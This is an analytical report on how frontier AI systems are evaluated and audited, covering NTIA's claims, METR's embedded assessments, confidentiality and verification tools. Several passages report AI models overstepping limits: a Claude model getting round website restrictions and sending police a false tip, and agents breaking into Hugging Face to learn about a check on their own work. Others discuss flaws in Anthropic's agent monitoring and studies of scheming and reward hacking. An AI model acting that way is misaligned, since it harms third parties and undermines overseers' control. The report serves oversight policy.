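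The UK's AI Security Institute says in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that it has built one of the largest safety evaluation teams in the world since November 2023. It still asks developers for regular technical discussions with their most experienced testers, advice on elicitation, and internal results to calibrate its own. This is sensible, given how much prompts and token budgets can change a score, but it means that even a well-funded government evaluator partly relies on the company under examination to tell it whether its elicitation was thorough enough.

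External evaluation methods have also had to catch up with the products they test. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, sending a prompt as a user would. OpenAI hopes its recommendations will inform emerging standards, so a developer is helping to write the methods outsiders will use to evaluate it. OpenAI probably knows more about testing agents than most outside evaluators, but it has an obvious interest in the results.

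Small outside teams can still find problems that large internal teams have missed. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic assessed the safety of each other's systems, an arrangement that falls between internal and external evaluation. The testers worked for the developer's main competitor, which also builds frontier models, so they should have had much the same skills and tools as the developer's own staff. A competitor has a reason to look hard for faults, but it also has a reason to soften its criticism if it expects a report on its own models in return. Brundage and colleagues consider the exchange promising but early. Such exchanges could quickly narrow the gap in expertise, but they would not give testers the developer's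 internal records or settle which tests to use, and few people would accept two competitors as each other's permanent auditors.

Outside the frontier companies, internal evaluation may not be very mature. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, interviewed people who work on AI in a large private firm and a public agency, along with six experts, most of them from financial and automotive companies. Some organisations had internal standards covering all their AI systems, but in others each team leader decided what to check and record. One interviewee said there was "no central team" to set documentation standards. NTIA's description may fit a large bank that has managed the risks of its models for years, but it fits these organisations less well.

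### Coverage and repetition

Brundage and colleagues found that outside assessments of frontier AI concentrate on what models can do and, increasingly, on tendencies such as deceiving users. Outsiders pay much less attention to how a company makes safety decisions or whether its staff feel able to raise concerns. They also tend to assess a model only once, and companies often update their systems without letting outsiders assess them again.

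A developer can run the same tests on every version of a model. OpenAI did something like this in September 2026, when it compared a new model with its predecessor and found that the new one behaved worse. An outsider who had tested only one of the two models could not have made the comparison.

On social impacts, however, outsiders publish far more than developers do. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, most of them entirely from third parties. It scored their coverage of seven topics: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the labour of people who prepare data and moderate content. A score of 0 meant no evaluation, 1 a vague mention, 2 a result with little explanation, and 3 enough detail to understand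 what the evaluator did. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations 2.64.

Developers had also begun to report less on some topics. Meta reported on bias in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for the most recent one in the study. In one of ten interviews with people at model developers, an employee of a for-profit company said such evaluations were often run only if they helped product adoption, affected business metrics or were required by regulation. Another interviewee said companies avoided reporting on the environment because they did not want to look bad.

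These scores measure how much evaluators disclosed, so a developer with thorough but secret bias tests would score 0. Reuel and colleagues' choice of sources probably widens the gap too. They searched for third-party papers about these topics and kept only peer-reviewed ones, which are likely to explain their methods, but they scored developers' release reports whether or not the developer had tried to cover the topic. They also left out reports by UK AISI, METR and Apollo Research, another evaluator, because those concern other risks, such as biological weapons. The study is good evidence that developers neglect to report on social impacts, but it does not show that outsiders do better tests for dangerous capabilities.

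Third parties could not fill every gap in developers' reporting, because only the developer knows how much computing power it used, how many people labelled its data and in which countries they worked. Just 8% of developers' reports covered data-labelling work, and third parties provided almost no further information about it.

Internal and external evaluations of ordinary business AI may both test too small a part of the system. Davis and colleagues cite earlier research in which over 57% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and only 3% targeted the full system. A model that reads scans accurately can still harm patients if software sends it the wrong records or doctors misread its warnings.

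### Documentation

An internal evaluation that nobody outside the company can read may be useful to the company, but it gives customers no assurance. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models released by nine leading Chinese developers between 2021 and mid-September 2026. SemiAnalysis could match published safety results to only 31 specific models, and only nine of those had results available by launch. The companies may have tested many of the other models privately, but customers have no way to find out.

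External evaluations are often badly documented as well. Brundage and colleagues found that the reports developers publish with new models sometimes mention third-party evaluators without naming them, and often omit the methods. Readers may know that someone outside the company tested a model but not who, for how long, or whether the developer had a say in what the evaluator published.

In a comment to NTIA, the research group ARC suggested that companies that cannot easily or securely give outsiders access should at least state publicly which dangerous capabilities they test for, how they test for them, and what they would do if they found them. Outsiders could then criticise the method even without access. The engineering association IEEE told NTIA that letting developers certify their own software was "a clear conflict of interest".

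### Independence, and how much independent auditing exists

External evaluations should by definition be more independent than internal ones, but outside evaluators depend on developers for access and sometimes for money. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, notes that questions about the field's independence persisted even as Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with third parties.

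Much of what researchers call AI auditing is not independent. Davis and colleagues screened 4,259 documents and found 58 on what they call system integration audits, about a third of them on healthcare. These audits examine how the parts of an AI system work together, and how the system works with other systems and with the people and organisations that use it. About two-thirds of the 58 documents proposed an audit approach rather than applying an existing one. Most lacked an external, independent auditor, and more than half did not specify who the auditor was. Nearly 75% took an internal approach, which Davis and colleagues link to the difficulty outsiders have in getting data and model details.

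The 58 documents contained more than 28 approaches and 33 qualities to assess, including accuracy, fairness and trust. Fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. Two hospitals that each followed a published audit method could therefore have checked quite different things.

However, the review is weaker evidence about external auditing than these figures suggest. Davis and colleagues deliberately included anything described as an audit, even if it was internal, so the lack of independent auditors shows how loosely people use the word rather than how well independent auditors perform. They mainly searched academic databases, which would not contain a consultancy's confidential audits and which draw on a field that rewards researchers for new proposals. The review came out in August 2026, but the searches date from November 2024, before most of the work by outside evaluators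 described so far. Most of the sources also concerned narrower systems, and only 29% covered general-purpose, generative or multimodal AI.

Kim and colleagues built a method and tried it out, which is more than most of the papers in that review did. Under their framework, an assessor first identifies who is responsible for each stage of an AI project, from the original idea to monitoring the finished system. The assessor then interviews those people, collects data, code and documents, and rates both the process and its results from "lagging" to "industry-leading". The final report gives the whole system one of four grades, the lowest of which means that the assessor did not get enough access to judge it.

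They tested the framework on two systems, each in an organisation with more than 1,000 employees. One was a private firm's tool for tagging business documents, which the firm had already withdrawn. They interviewed four employees about it and found that managers had pushed for the tool to show they were doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it was technically feasible. The other was a public agency's system for allocating housing assistance, which was still being tested. They interviewed seven people there, including an end user who wanted to know how the model would affect people in need of housing but had no way to get concrete information. In one of the projects, the developers had consulted the intended users too little and ended up "building something that no one was asking for".

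A capability test would not have found any of these problems, and an internal team might have been reluctant to tell its managers about the first. But the pilots are weak evidence of how well third-party assurance works. The people who designed the framework also applied it, and they revised it between the two pilots. They did not collect the data, performance results or documentation of either system, so they tested the part of the framework that rates process but barely tested the part that rates results. PwC, which sells assurance services, helped to fund the work. Kim and colleagues call their evidence exploratory and want long-term studies that compare teams using the framework with teams that do not.

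Companies' reluctance to accept third-party assurance may be a bigger obstacle than the lack of a method for it. One expert, a lawyer at a large car company, could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with agreeing to it, because they thought internal teams know the business and the system better. Experts suggested that companies might be more willing if the process were designed for their industry.

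### Effect on decisions

The most direct evidence on whether outside evaluations matter comes from Casper, Singh, Kamachee and Raedler, who tried to find out what happened after evaluators reported a problem. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by the Belfer Center in November 2026, covers 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, dating from March 2023 to August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. The researchers classified 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that could pose a credible safety hazard under developers' own published safety frameworks.

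Of the 211 findings, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For each of these, the researchers looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company had publicly documented and explicitly attributed to the finding. They found none for 154 of the 179 (86%). They also found some uptake in government policy for 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

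The 86% figure is better understood as the share of serious findings for which the public cannot confirm that the company acted, not necessarily the share that companies ignored. A developer would count as not having responded if it quietly retrained its model after reading a report, or if it fixed the problem publicly without crediting the evaluator. Companies have reasons to do either, since admitting that an outsider found a hazard might attract lawsuits or bad press. The lack of public confirmation is still a serious weakness in a system meant to let people rely on developers without trusting them.

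Nobody has published a count of how many problems developers' own staff find and how many of those lead to a fix, so the study's figure of 14% of outside findings with a documented response may be better or worse than the internal rate. Casper also co-wrote the papers by Brundage, by Charnock and Tlaie, and by Charnock and Williams cited above. Much of the recent evidence that outsiders have too little access and influence therefore comes from an overlapping group of researchers who want them to have more. Similarly, NTIA's evidence for the opposite emphasis came from industry.

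Internal evaluations can affect whether a model is released. In late September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had expected to put into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, the following month. The company confirmed that the reason was safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within the scope it was authorised to work in and the other of whether it reported the actions it had taken (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

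Withholding a nearly finished model is expensive, so OpenAI's decision to do so is strong evidence that its managers took the test results seriously. But OpenAI set the passing standard and ran the tests itself. Outsiders cannot tell from this case whether the standard was high enough, or how many earlier models barely met it. They probably would not have heard about the tests if OpenAI had released the model without mentioning them.

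Anthropic's experience shows what internal checks can miss. In October 2026, it published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, an account of occasions on which Claude had acted on real websites when nobody meant it to. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, the model had met a restriction and found a way around it when it should have stopped. In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent Philadelphia's police a false tip through a website about unsolved murders. The tip ended up marked as spam. It took two months for the incident to be detected and reported, which the police called "unacceptable", as Fortune reported that month in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...*

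Anthropic considered the overall impact minimal, but it investigated, published its findings and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. An outsider without the company's logs could hardly have discovered that a model had sent the police a false tip. But even the people with the best access took two months to notice. Some of the harm came from the company's own testing, so more internal evaluation might not have helped without better supervision.

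Both cases are public because the companies disclosed them, and they don't show how often internal evaluators miss problems or get overruled by managers. They do suggest why insiders' greatest natural advantage is in the part of maturity that concerns effect on decisions. Jain's team could take its results to the people who decide on a release, while an outside evaluator can publish a report and hope that someone responds.

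### Which gaps standards would close

NTIA's statement is fairly accurate for frontier developers' access, staff and ability to repeat tests. It is doubtful for documentation and wrong for independence. Many ordinary businesses do not have a mature internal programme to compare with external evaluations. Missing standards explain only some of the differences between internal and external evaluations.

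| Part of maturity | Who is ahead | Main reason | What a standard could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal, except where a business buys its AI | Developers and vendors control it | Define the minimum for each type of audit |
| Staff and tools | Internal at frontier developers; uneven elsewhere | Money and experience | Save auditors from designing every method afresh |
| Coverage | Internal for company systems; external for published work on social impacts | Access for outsiders, incentives for developers | List the risks that both must examine |
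| Repetition | Internal | Access and money | Specify which changes require another test |
| Documentation | Neither | Few agreed formats and little incentive to publish | Require the same details from everyone |
| Independence | External, with some dependence on developers | Who pays and who grants access | Limit conflicts of interest |
| Effect on decisions | Probably internal | Outsiders have no authority, and companies need not reply | Set a form and deadline for responses |

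Standards would help documentation most, since common reporting rules would take little effort and need no breakthrough in measurement. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) says that talk of "auditing" companies is premature because they do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify. Standards would help with this too, but some of what she wants cannot simply be written into a standard, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control.

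For finding problems, access and money seem to matter more than standards. An auditor with a perfect standard for testing AI agents, but only one week with the public version of a model, would know nothing about a more capable model inside the company. METR had no such standard in March 2026, but one person with three weeks and the right access found flaws that Anthropic could fix. Money limits how often anyone can do this. Brundage and colleagues guessed that even their lightest audit would cost at least $300,000. A frontier developer can easily afford that, but the owner of a document-tagging tool would hardly consider it.

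More access would not remove the need for standards, because even an evaluator working inside the company needs criteria for judging what they find. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make external evaluation results useful now that leading companies have promised to let evaluators see their operations.

Standards can also help auditors get access. Davis and colleagues point to medical devices, where participating authorities have agreed on a single audit programme and get full access to the systems they audit. If an AI standard specified which logs and model versions an auditor must see, a developer could no longer justify refusing by saying that nobody had agreed on what was reasonable. But it could still refuse unless a law, a customer or an insurer required access.

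## Confidential review and external verification

Developers that give an auditor access usually want some control over what the auditor publishes. NTIA's point about candour is one reason, since staff who expect publicity may search less thoroughly for faults. Critics answer that if developers decide what outsiders learn, the public again has to rely on the developers' word. As a compromise, a company can keep its documents private but let an outside party assess them.

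### Why companies want confidentiality

NTIA relied on comments from two trade associations for its claim that outside pressure can weaken self-examination. BSA argued that forcing companies to publish their internal assessments would change their incentives "and result in less thorough examinations that do not surface as many issues", as NTIA quotes it. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association also thought public disclosure could inhibit a full review.

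Requiring a company to publish everything it finds could plausibly discourage it from looking for problems. Suppose an engineer suspects that an agent sometimes deletes files it should keep. She could spend a week trying to prove it, or run the usual tests and move on. If the company has to publish whatever she finds, her manager may prefer the usual tests, because the investigation might lead to a bad headline and nobody outside the company will notice if it is skipped. Staff might also describe problems vaguely, or discuss them by phone to avoid leaving a record.

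Companies also worry about lawsuits, because a memo warning that a model is dangerous could help a plaintiff show that the company knew about a hazard and released the model anyway. But keeping the memo unpublished offers limited protection, since a court may order the company to hand it over.

*An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) gives two further reasons for not publishing everything relevant to Anthropic's safety work. Some of the information, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive, and some could help malicious actors. In March 2026, for example, METR found vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring, and a full description published before Anthropic had fixed them would have told attackers what to try.

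Each reason justifies a different restriction. A security flaw needs to stay secret until someone fixes it, while instructions for making a pathogen may need to stay secret permanently. A company has to keep trade secrets from its competitors but can show them to an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement. BSA and the insurers applied the candour argument to publication. NTIA widened it to "external scrutiny", which would include an auditor who reads the same documents in confidence and publishes only an opinion. The two comments, as NTIA cites them, do not support that broader claim.

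### Why outsiders want verification

Outsiders have to worry about selective disclosure as well as the conflict of interest in self-assessment. A developer can mislead people just by choosing what to disclose, without making a false statement. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report shows how much can depend on a few words.

The public version stated that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Someone who read only this version could reasonably have imagined a factor of 1.3. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares it with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private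 report implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Both sides of the debate can use this case. Anthropic was franker with a small audience than with the public, which fits the candour argument. But the public learned about the difference only because an outsider had read the private version and was free to discuss it. The case also counts slightly against NTIA's broader claim. Anthropic had worked with METR on several reviews of its Risk Reports over the previous year, so its staff had reason to expect METR to read the private version. They included the awkward estimate anyway. However, the case only concerns how Anthropic worded a result, so it doesn't show whether staff would have investigated less if they had expected to publish everything.

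Secrecy can also make companies less thorough. Suppose one company tests an agent 3,000 times and another tests a similar agent 30 times, and neither sees a failure. The first result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.1%, and the second with a rate of up to about 10%. If both companies announce only that they "found no failures", a buyer cannot tell which one tested more. The first company has paid for 100 times as many runs and gained no advantage, so it may do fewer next year.

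### Candour in aviation and medicine

Aviation has the best-known system of confidential safety reporting. Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes identifying details. The FAA generally does not use the reports to punish people, except in cases involving accidents or crimes. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty.

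NASA then puts many of the reports in a public database, where anyone can learn about a hazard without learning who reported it. The FAA had started a similar programme of its own in 1975, but people were wary of confessing to their regulator, so it handed the reports to NASA, a trusted third party, to get more candour.

AI developers could not copy the aviation reporting system exactly. Thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft, so removing a name and a flight number does much to hide who filed a report. But there are only a few frontier AI developers, so a detailed account of an incident might identify one of them at once. The number of aviation reports also does not show how much confidentiality increased candour, because nobody ran the same system without it.

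Most American states restrict the use of hospital peer review records in malpractice lawsuits so that doctors can criticise each other's work more freely. A 2005 federal law added protection for safety analyses that hospitals share with patient safety organisations. Patients can still get their medical records, so the protection covers a hospital's discussion of an error but not the facts of the treatment. A similar rule for AI might protect engineers' internal discussion of an incident but give auditors the logs. Lawmakers passed these protections because they believed doctors would be more candid, but that belief is weaker evidence than a measurement of how doctors behave.

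Courts have not always accepted that candid reviews require confidentiality. In *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC* (1990), the university argued that professors would review colleagues less candidly if discrimination investigators could obtain the files. The US Supreme Court unanimously refused to create a special privilege for them. It accepted that some reviewers might become less candid, but thought that others might support their opinions with more specific examples. Staff at an AI company might also do better work if they knew that a competent outsider would read it.

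Even if BSA is right that publication would make staff less thorough, it could still lead to safer models. Suppose a model has 100 faults. In a private review, staff find 60 and managers fix half of them, or 30. If the company has to publish the results, staff find only 45, but managers fix 80% of them, or 36, because they know customers will read the list. If managers fixed fewer than 30 of the 45, publication would leave more faults than private review. These numbers are invented, and no developer has published the real ones.

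### Who sees, who concludes and what gets published

An audit's confidentiality is better described by who sees the evidence, who controls the conclusion, and what the public gets to read than by the common labels "open" and "closed". METR's engagements in 2026 combined these elements in different ways.

| Engagement | What METR saw | Who controlled the conclusion | What the public got |
|---|---|---|---|
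| Pilot at four companies, February to March | The companies' most capable internal models, with their raw reasoning, and other non-public information | METR | A report containing only the non-public information that the companies had approved |
| Investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, August | About 1,300 transcripts, during six days at OpenAI | METR, on seven agreed questions | An account of more than 90 pages, with no important cuts |
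| Review of Anthropic's arguments about misalignment, October | The internal version of the Risk Report | METR, though Anthropic could veto publication | The review, without redactions |
| Assessment of Anthropic's research speed, November | Internal data and about 15 interviews, over 11 weeks | METR | The main conclusions, without most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

In the four-company pilot, METR also wrote each company a private report, which could include detailed criticism that the public did not see. BSA's members might like this arrangement, as long as the public report remains detailed enough to be useful.

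The August investigation shows that short visits can add a lot when the evidence is good and the questions are clear. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) describes how Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and two METR staff members analysed the transcripts over three visits to OpenAI. They concluded that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to gather information about a check on their work that OpenAI never ran. OpenAI could redact the investigators' findings, but they stated that it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

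Outsiders may also want to know how an auditor's opinion changed after the company saw it. METR published two versions of its review of Anthropic's February report. The original assessed the report as METR had received it, and the updated version accounted for changes that Anthropic was expected to make. METR recommended the original to readers. Publishing both versions let Anthropic improve its report while preserving the record of its earlier problems.

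### What METR learned from the withheld examples

The October review is a useful test because METR saw more than the public but much less than an employee. Anthropic had argued that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developer did not intend. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed as a best guess, but they relied mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

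Anthropic had left some examples out of the public version of its report. After reading them, the reviewers thought that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, and they could tell readers so without describing the examples. Readers learned that the missing evidence was unfavourable, but they could not judge how much weaker the monitoring was or whether another expert would have reached the same conclusion.

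The withheld examples did not reverse the conclusion about the July models, because METR's agreement depended mostly on what those models were unable to do. Withholding such examples could matter more for later models. If a model becomes capable of causing a catastrophe, limited ability is no longer a reason to call the risk low. The quality of the monitoring then matters much more, and the public would have too favourable an impression of it.

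The reviewers could notice weaknesses in the argument of Anthropic's internal report and differences between its two versions. They worked only from that report, so they could not check whether Anthropic had omitted other examples from both versions.

Anthropic did not use its veto, and METR changed none of its conclusions after receiving the company's comments. However, the right to veto can still make published reviews misleading as a group, even if each one is honest and free of redactions. If a developer commissioned ten reviews and blocked the three most critical, the public would see only the seven fairly favorable ones. A contract that lets the auditor at least disclose that the company blocked a report would largely solve this problem.

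METR had far better access for the assessment it published in November, but it could share less of what it saw. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes work by the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff between 12 August and 29 October. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the multiple were close to 1.3 or 3.

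According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions and disclose that redactions had affected the evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

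Such a table shows readers where the gaps are, but they still have to trust METR's judgement heavily, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to combine it. On the public benchmark data, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on the analysis method. An independent expert could dispute the choice of method but couldn't examine the evidence that Anthropic had removed.

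Giving auditors better access can make their reports harder for outsiders to check. An auditor who uses only the public version of a model can usually publish everything, while one who studies training methods will find the details competitors would most like to have and may have to withhold them. A second auditor with the same access would help, because the two could disagree publicly about a conclusion even if neither could publish all its reasons.

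### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. He compared this to banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the bank. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI on 12 September. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving such access to METR. On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors.

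| Term | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | "Employee-like" for six people, with company equipment and office space | Selected models, records and staff, depending on the assessor |
| Scope | Risks from Anthropic's models and its safety practices | A separate topic for each assessor |
| Redaction and delay | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
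| Veto | None | Assessors publish independently, but Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models |
| Payment | None, but Anthropic has supplied free tokens | None for METR or Transluce; OpenAI pays for Transluce's computing |

Anthropic gave the six METR staff nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk assessors have. It gave up the veto it had held over the October review, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. Its evaluators other than METR have less access and more limited rights to publish.

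OpenAI's assessors have narrower jobs. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the methods meant to align or control them. The team will examine whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether someone reading a model's reasoning would notice it. METR's first task is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. OpenAI chose the run, but METR can set its own priorities within it.

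Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out unusually detailed terms. Starting in early December, Transluce staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). They will use a handful of models, including at least one unreleased model, and can read the models' raw reasoning. Transluce can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report publicly what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions.

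Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. The most serious restriction is probably the ban on publishing results about internal-only models. If Transluce found that a released model deceives users in 1% of test runs and an unreleased one does so in 10%, it could publish only the 1% figure. Its full, unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody outside OpenAI's management would see the 10% figure, but customers and other researchers would not, even if OpenAI's staff already used the unreleased model every day.

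Goodfire's role is different again. OpenAI says the work is mainly for its own researchers, who will use it to make safety improvements (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Mowshowitz thought it resembled contract work, and accountants would probably call it consulting, even though Goodfire also plans to publish some of what it learns. Outsiders should therefore not rely on it as they would on an independent opinion, though this does not make the work less valuable.

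### What employees can tell an assessor

Documents rarely explain why a team ignored a warning, so interviews are an important part of an audit. Apollo Research may not publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

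This rule can stop a rumour from being published as a finding, but it can also give OpenAI considerable influence over findings that depend on what people remember. For example, if a researcher tells Apollo that a manager dismissed an alert, Apollo can publish that if a log confirms it, but needs OpenAI's attestation if the manager dismissed the alert in a corridor conversation that left no record.

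OpenAI also decides in advance which employees Apollo may talk to freely. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Aviation regulators went to some trouble to avoid learning who had reported a mistake. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI would probably find out which employee had come forward, and that seems likely to discourage the candour that companies say they want to protect.

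Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI's Lama Ahmad countered that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

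OpenAI also told NPR that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations. This is strictly true, since no recognised standards body has agreed on any. But Anthropic gave METR broader access a month earlier without one. The lack of a standard does not explain why assessors cannot read Slack, though having one would make it harder for OpenAI to describe a limited arrangement as "employee-like".

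### The AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions

OpenAI had a proposal to compare its terms with. On 18 September, the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter signed by more than 100 researchers and others, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) contains five conditions, on independence, variety of evaluators, transparency, protection from retaliation, and access. Several signatories run organisations that evaluate AI and might benefit if companies accept the conditions.

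To count as independent, an evaluator must keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the company, and accept no payment that depends on its findings, though an ordinary fee would still be allowed. METR and Transluce go further by accepting no payment for these assessments. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* extends this policy to all its risk assessment exercises, though companies provide access and tokens. However, each Transluce employee who takes part needs OpenAI's approval. OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which is reasonable for people who will handle secrets, but it could also use this power to exclude critics.

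Refusing payment does not remove every conflict of interest. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated someone under audit would usually have a conflict of interest, and Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw by that standard. That may be too pessimistic, since an assessor can assign different people to an assessment, but the objection is reasonable in a field so small that many of the people qualified to judge a frontier developer know someone who works there.

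The Forum wants several organisations with different expertise, and wants companies to let them disclose how their conclusions differ. OpenAI does fairly well on variety because it chose four organisations. Anthropic also has more than one evaluator, but METR has the broadest access, so nobody else is in a good position to challenge METR's reading of the evidence.

The Forum's transparency condition would allow companies to redact material only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety, through a process with a time limit. Most of what Anthropic removed from the November assessment could probably qualify as intellectual property, so a report could meet the condition with most of the best evidence removed, and readers might be unable to check it. OpenAI's ban on publishing results about unreleased models breaches the condition more clearly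 because it covers all such findings, even those that would reveal no secret. Both companies allow their evaluators to explain how redactions affected their conclusions, and OpenAI lets Transluce take concerns directly to the board's committee, as the Forum recommends.

Protecting evaluators from retaliation is harder. The Forum wants safeguards against lawsuits, and wants funding to continue if an evaluator reaches an unflattering conclusion. An unpaid evaluator has no fee to lose, but it could lose its access. Gyges objects that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. This makes the comparison with bank supervisors weak, because a bank cannot dismiss its regulator. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff for the job.

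The Forum asks for access to the same systems, data and physical spaces that senior staff use for comparable risk assessments, and for candid one-to-one conversations. Anthropic comes close to meeting this request in its arrangement with METR. OpenAI clearly does not, based on Transluce's description of its own access.

In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, an article for the law and policy site Just Security, Aswad (2026) also questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. METR can inform the public and embarrass Anthropic, which is useful, but it cannot order the company to fix a problem or withdraw a model. Anyone who takes oversight to mean that kind of power will be disappointed even if Anthropic meets all five conditions.

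Useful standards for the terms of access do not have to wait for better science. They can specify that an evaluator may disclose a refusal, or that a company has 30 days to request redactions, without a new way to measure deception. The Forum has published a standard for such terms, called AEF-1, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its pilot. AEF-1 is not a consensus standard, but it could give readers a common format for comparing engagements, although it would not make the tests themselves comparable. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

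### Testing material without copying it

Some disputes over access arise because a developer fears that an auditor will take material away. The simplest solution is to keep the material with the developer. For example, Transluce's staff will work at OpenAI on devices that OpenAI provides, and may run some of their own tools on the models, so they can test a model without possessing its weights.

Software can further limit what an auditor sees. Suppose a developer has 10,000 private transcripts of an agent at work. The auditor writes a program that looks for cheating, and the developer runs it on its own servers and shares only the total. If the program finds 400 cases, the auditor learns that the rate is 4% without reading any customer's code.

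The auditor then has to know that the developer ran the right program. A secure enclave, a protected area inside a processor, can help by isolating the calculation from the rest of the computer and producing a signed record of which program it ran. Developers can also publish a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file, before the audit begins. If someone later changes even one transcript, the fingerprint will no longer match. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove a mathematical statement about secret data without revealing the data, but producing such a proof takes far more computing than an ordinary test.

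All these tools can only protect and check the material the developer supplies. An enclave can confirm that a program examined 10,000 transcripts, but not whether the developer left out another 500. Enclaves can also have security flaws, and an auditor who asks enough narrow questions may be able to reconstruct some of the private data from the answers.

A program also finds only what its author thought to look for. Greenblatt and his colleagues had to work out why a large group of agents had broken into another company, and they probably could not have learned this from a count of known types of cheating. Someone needs to read at least a sample of the transcripts. Privacy tools are therefore most useful for repeating a well-understood measurement, perhaps every month or at several companies, after people with deeper access have worked out what to measure.

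### When the criteria are secret

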